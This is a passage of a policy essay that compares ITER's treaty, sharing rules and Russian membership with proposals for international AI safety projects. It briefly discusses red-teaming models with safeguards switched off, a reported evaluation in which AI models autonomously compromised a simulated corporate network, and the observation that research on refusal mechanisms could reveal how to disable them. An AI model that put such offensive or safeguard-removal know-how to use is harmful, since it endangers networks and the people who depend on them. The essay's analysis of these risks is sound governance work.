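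Once it opened, the laboratory would have to keep buying new equipment, and ITER's rule that members must approve the total budget unanimously would seriously hinder this. An AI project with the same rule would need every member's consent whenever its computing needs outgrew that budget, which could happen within a year or two at the current pace.

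## Dual use and private control of the leading models

Ho and colleagues worry that their AI Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies that build advanced AI, that those companies might refuse to share their models, and that sharing the models might spread dangerous technology. These worries are not about cost or delay, and ITER is only a limited guide to them, because its members own the reactor that their scientists will study and have little reason to fear that someone will copy it.

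### The three caveats and their remedies

Safety researchers may work best alongside the people who build the models, because this helps them understand the systems better. Each company also needs its own safety experts. Ho and colleagues would therefore offer company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project. They add that the problem may shrink if AI safety becomes an established practice separate from research and development.

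ITER's rules show why dual appointments could be awkward. The treaty (published in full with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006) allows members to second staff, but the ITER Organization owns whatever they invent there, and they may not take instructions from any outside authority. An AI company would be unlikely to lend its best researchers on these terms, but looser terms would make it harder to tell whose interests a researcher was serving.

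The second worry is that access to companies' models will be difficult to negotiate. Ho and colleagues expect this because the models and the methods behind them are among a company's most valuable assets, and outside access could leak them. Someone who works with a model might illegally copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), train a clone on its answers, or work out how the company designed and trained it. The third worry is that the same leaks could give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it.

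For both of these, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and tightening security. The Project could divide up information so that few people see all of it, and review research internally, provided that other scientists could still scrutinise the results. It could also match access to the type of research:

- **Red-teaming and other tests of behaviour** can work through an interface. The tester sends requests and reads the answers, much as an attacker posing as a customer would.
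- **Interpretability** needs the weights and the model's design. Researchers want to know what happens between the request and the answer, so they have to record the numbers that the model computes along the way, and often change some of them to see what difference it makes. Ho and colleagues think they may not need the latest models, which are the most sensitive.

The division is less clear in practice. Companies build safeguards into their public interfaces, so a tester who wants to know what a model could do without those safeguards needs special permission. A company could also run interpretability experiments for outsiders while keeping the weights on its own servers. Access through an interface still carries some risk that others will copy the model's abilities. Ho and colleagues cite Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers trained in 2023 partly on the answers of an OpenAI model.

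Restricting membership would probably do the most to reassure companies. But Ho and colleagues want the Project to have broad membership eventually, so that developers around the world recognise and use its findings.

### What ITER's members share

Under Article 20 of the treaty, members must use whatever they make or receive through ITER "solely for peaceful purposes". They may not pass it to anyone who would use it for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful end. No inspection system enforces this. Members may do as they like with technology they developed independently, and none has to hand over anything that its own export-control laws forbid it to share.

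ITER's members share inventions more freely for research than for business. For publicly funded fusion research, they give one another free, permanent licences to the inventions they make for ITER. For commercial fusion, they must offer licences on terms at least as good as those they give to outsiders. Suppliers can keep their existing trade secrets. ITER may use these for free to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep them confidential. Other members can expect at most a commercial licence or the chance to buy the same part.

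These terms suit a technology with limited military value. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes ITER and CERN as scientific projects "without significant dual-use implications" and calls this a serious difference from AI. The description is broadly right, although tritium, one of ITER's two fuels, also increases the power of nuclear warheads.

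Russia's membership has tested the arrangement. The treaty lets members withdraw but has no procedure for expelling one, and adding one would require an amendment ratified by every member, including Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU barred Russian state institutions from various research programmes, but Russian engineers still work at ITER, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament that a country can leave only by its own choice. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, one of those members, Teodorescu Måwe (2025), had called Russia's role "deeply problematic" but accepted that excluding Russia would endanger the whole project.

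ITER's dependence on parts from each member helps to explain why. Russia made the ring-shaped magnet for the top of the reactor, and Euronews (2022) reported that a ban on Russian ships in European ports had delayed the magnet's departure, due that May. Leonid Khimchenko, a senior scientist, said the tokamak would not work without it. CERN, where Russia was never a member, had an easier choice and ended most of its cooperation with the country in November 2024.

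ITER has continued to strengthen its Russian ties. In June 2026, Director-General Barabaschi signed an agreement with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and doctoral training, according to ITER (2026). On 3 December, the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted the institute's head, Mikhail Kovalchuk, as saying that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management.

This resilience is impressive for a fusion experiment, but uncomfortable. Russian industry has also benefited from ITER. Harici reports that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, gained a plant able to make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year for its work on ITER. Rosatom also makes Russia's nuclear weapons. In an AI project, a similar treaty would let a member keep its access even after it had become an enemy of the others.

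### Whether rivals could share AI as freely

AI's military value is easiest to see in cyberattacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was well protected, nobody had planted a way in, and the models did original security research to find one. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

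The models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real network with an alert security team would be harder to attack. An earlier outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

The institute nevertheless thinks its result supports a "Critical" cyber rating for both models. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

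A joint safety laboratory would want to study models like these with their safeguards off. If it shared them as freely as ITER's members share research inventions, it would also give every member's intelligence service a cheap and capable hacking tool. A peaceful-use clause would offer little protection, because a government could run a copied model in secret on its own computers.

Some findings would also be risky to share. Researchers who discover what makes a model refuse harmful requests may also have discovered how to stop it refusing. But methods for monitoring a model or training it to be honest mostly help their users without making attacks easier. Rivals could plausibly exchange these methods while keeping their models to themselves. This would be closer to the exchanges between Soviet and Western fusion scientists than to ITER, because it would not need a shared machine.

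Secrecy may not protect the models for long, however. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. If the gap stays that small, anyone who can afford the hardware will soon be able to run something like today's leading models, and a treaty will not be able to control who gets them.

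This weakens the case for strict secrecy but doesn't remove it. Raschka's estimate comes from general benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap for cybersecurity. A gap of half a year would give defenders time to use the closed models to find and repair flaws in important software. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, and a leak of one of those would erase a lead of more than three months.

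The small gap helps interpretability research. A joint laboratory could study Kimi's weights without asking any company for permission, and the results might well apply to closed models of a similar design. The laboratory would still need help from the companies that make closed models to find faults caused by their training methods. The access problem described in Ho et al. (2023) is therefore less severe than it looked in 2023, at least for research that does not depend on the latest models.

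### Owners and suppliers

ITER's members own the project and hire companies to supply its parts, whereas companies own the leading AI models, so a joint project would need their permission to use them. ITER's rules on trade secrets might offer a starting point for an agreement. Suppliers identify which information is confidential, and ITER may use it only for certain purposes and must pay compensation for misuse.

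A magnet manufacturer agrees to this because it wants the contract, but an AI company already has customers and would gain much less from lending its model. Compensation would also be a poor remedy for a leak, since nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights.

Fusion also has private developers, but on a much smaller scale than AI. They had raised about $9.8 billion in total by July 2025, according to the Fusion Industry Association. Microsoft alone was spending about twice that on data centres every quarter in 2024. Private fusion projects have also been delayed. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, originally planned to start running its SPARC tokamak in 2025, but by that year was aiming for 2027.

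ITER held a workshop for private fusion companies in May 2024 and has begun sharing its experience of designing and building a large tokamak with them. Under the treaty, members can also sublicense ITER's inventions to their own companies for commercial fusion. Knowledge therefore flows largely from the public project to private firms, whereas a joint AI project would depend on private firms sharing what they know.

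Even in fusion, sharing may become harder as the technology gets closer to commercial use. When Jørgensen visited the site in September 2026, he said that the EU wanted to be the first in the world to commercialise fusion, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. Several of the EU's ITER partners presumably want to be first too.

### The access that outsiders have won

Governments have obtained some access to AI companies' models without creating anything like ITER. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major models before and after release. The UK institute has also run cyber tests with safeguards off, which requires access well beyond an ordinary customer's. Such access allows much of the work that Ho and colleagues thought could be done through an interface.

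METR has gone further and examined a company's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said publicly that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration.

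However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This may be a sensible precaution, since Ho and colleagues also worry that research access could help dangerous technology spread. The redactions also serve Anthropic's interests, because the same information could help its competitors. Readers can't tell how much each reason mattered, and other scientists can't check METR's conclusion against the missing evidence.

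ITER requires scientific results to be made public after a reasonable delay for obtaining patents or other protection. AI companies would probably not accept this for everything a joint project learned from their models. A workable agreement might instead let a small group of the project's researchers see all the evidence and decide what to publish, so that the companies did not have the final say.

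### Projects that would include the companies

Two proposals start from private control of the leading models. Both would build advanced AI, unlike the AI Safety Project, so they are closer to Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a different precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began with a US-backed company and a small group of allies:

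- **1962:** Congress creates COMSAT, a private company in which telephone and telegraph carriers hold half the shares and the general public the other half.
- **1964:** the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia sign interim agreements to found Intelsat, with COMSAT as manager. The United States has 60.1 percent of the votes and can never fall below 50.5 percent.
- **1965:** Intelsat launches its first satellite.
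- **1969:** its satellites reach every continent.
- **1973:** permanent agreements take effect and cap the American share of the votes at 40 percent.
- **2001:** Intelsat becomes a private company.

The United States was the only member with a guaranteed veto under the interim rules, whereas any ITER member can block a decision that must be unanimous. For the most important decisions, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on certain matters, such as the budget or contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies were competitive on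 price and quality.

Intelsat is a better model than ITER for a project that expects to earn money, but its founders acted before any commercial satellite network existed, partly to prevent the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. Governments now lack that advantage, because AI companies already have the models, the researchers and more than a billion users. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that governments were more involved in satellites than they have been in AI, and that AI has more important military uses. Armed forces could set up their own satellite systems and leave Intelsat to civilians. Military and civilian uses of AI are harder to separate, because the same model can be used to write software for a bank and to attack its network.

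Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. He considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the military stakes and the risk of espionage. His preferred precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. How much each ally pays determines its tier, which affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield admits the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, so following it instead of ITER would not obviously make an AI project faster.

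Companies would bring money and expertise to his partnership and could profit from the results. He thinks this is the most likely way to win their willing cooperation. Allies would bring chip-making equipment from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan and researchers from Britain and Canada. He ranks the partnership against purely private and purely national projects on seven criteria, placing it first on five, including safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility.

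These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and some depend on the partnership having a clear lead. He argues that it could then take its time over safety because no competitor would be close behind. This is less convincing given Raschka's estimate that a Chinese company has already released a model only about three months behind the best public ones. Control of the chip supply might widen the gap again, but if it didn't, the partnership would face the same pressure to hurry that companies face now. Belfield allows for agreements with adversaries, but only in the last of five phases, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining private projects.
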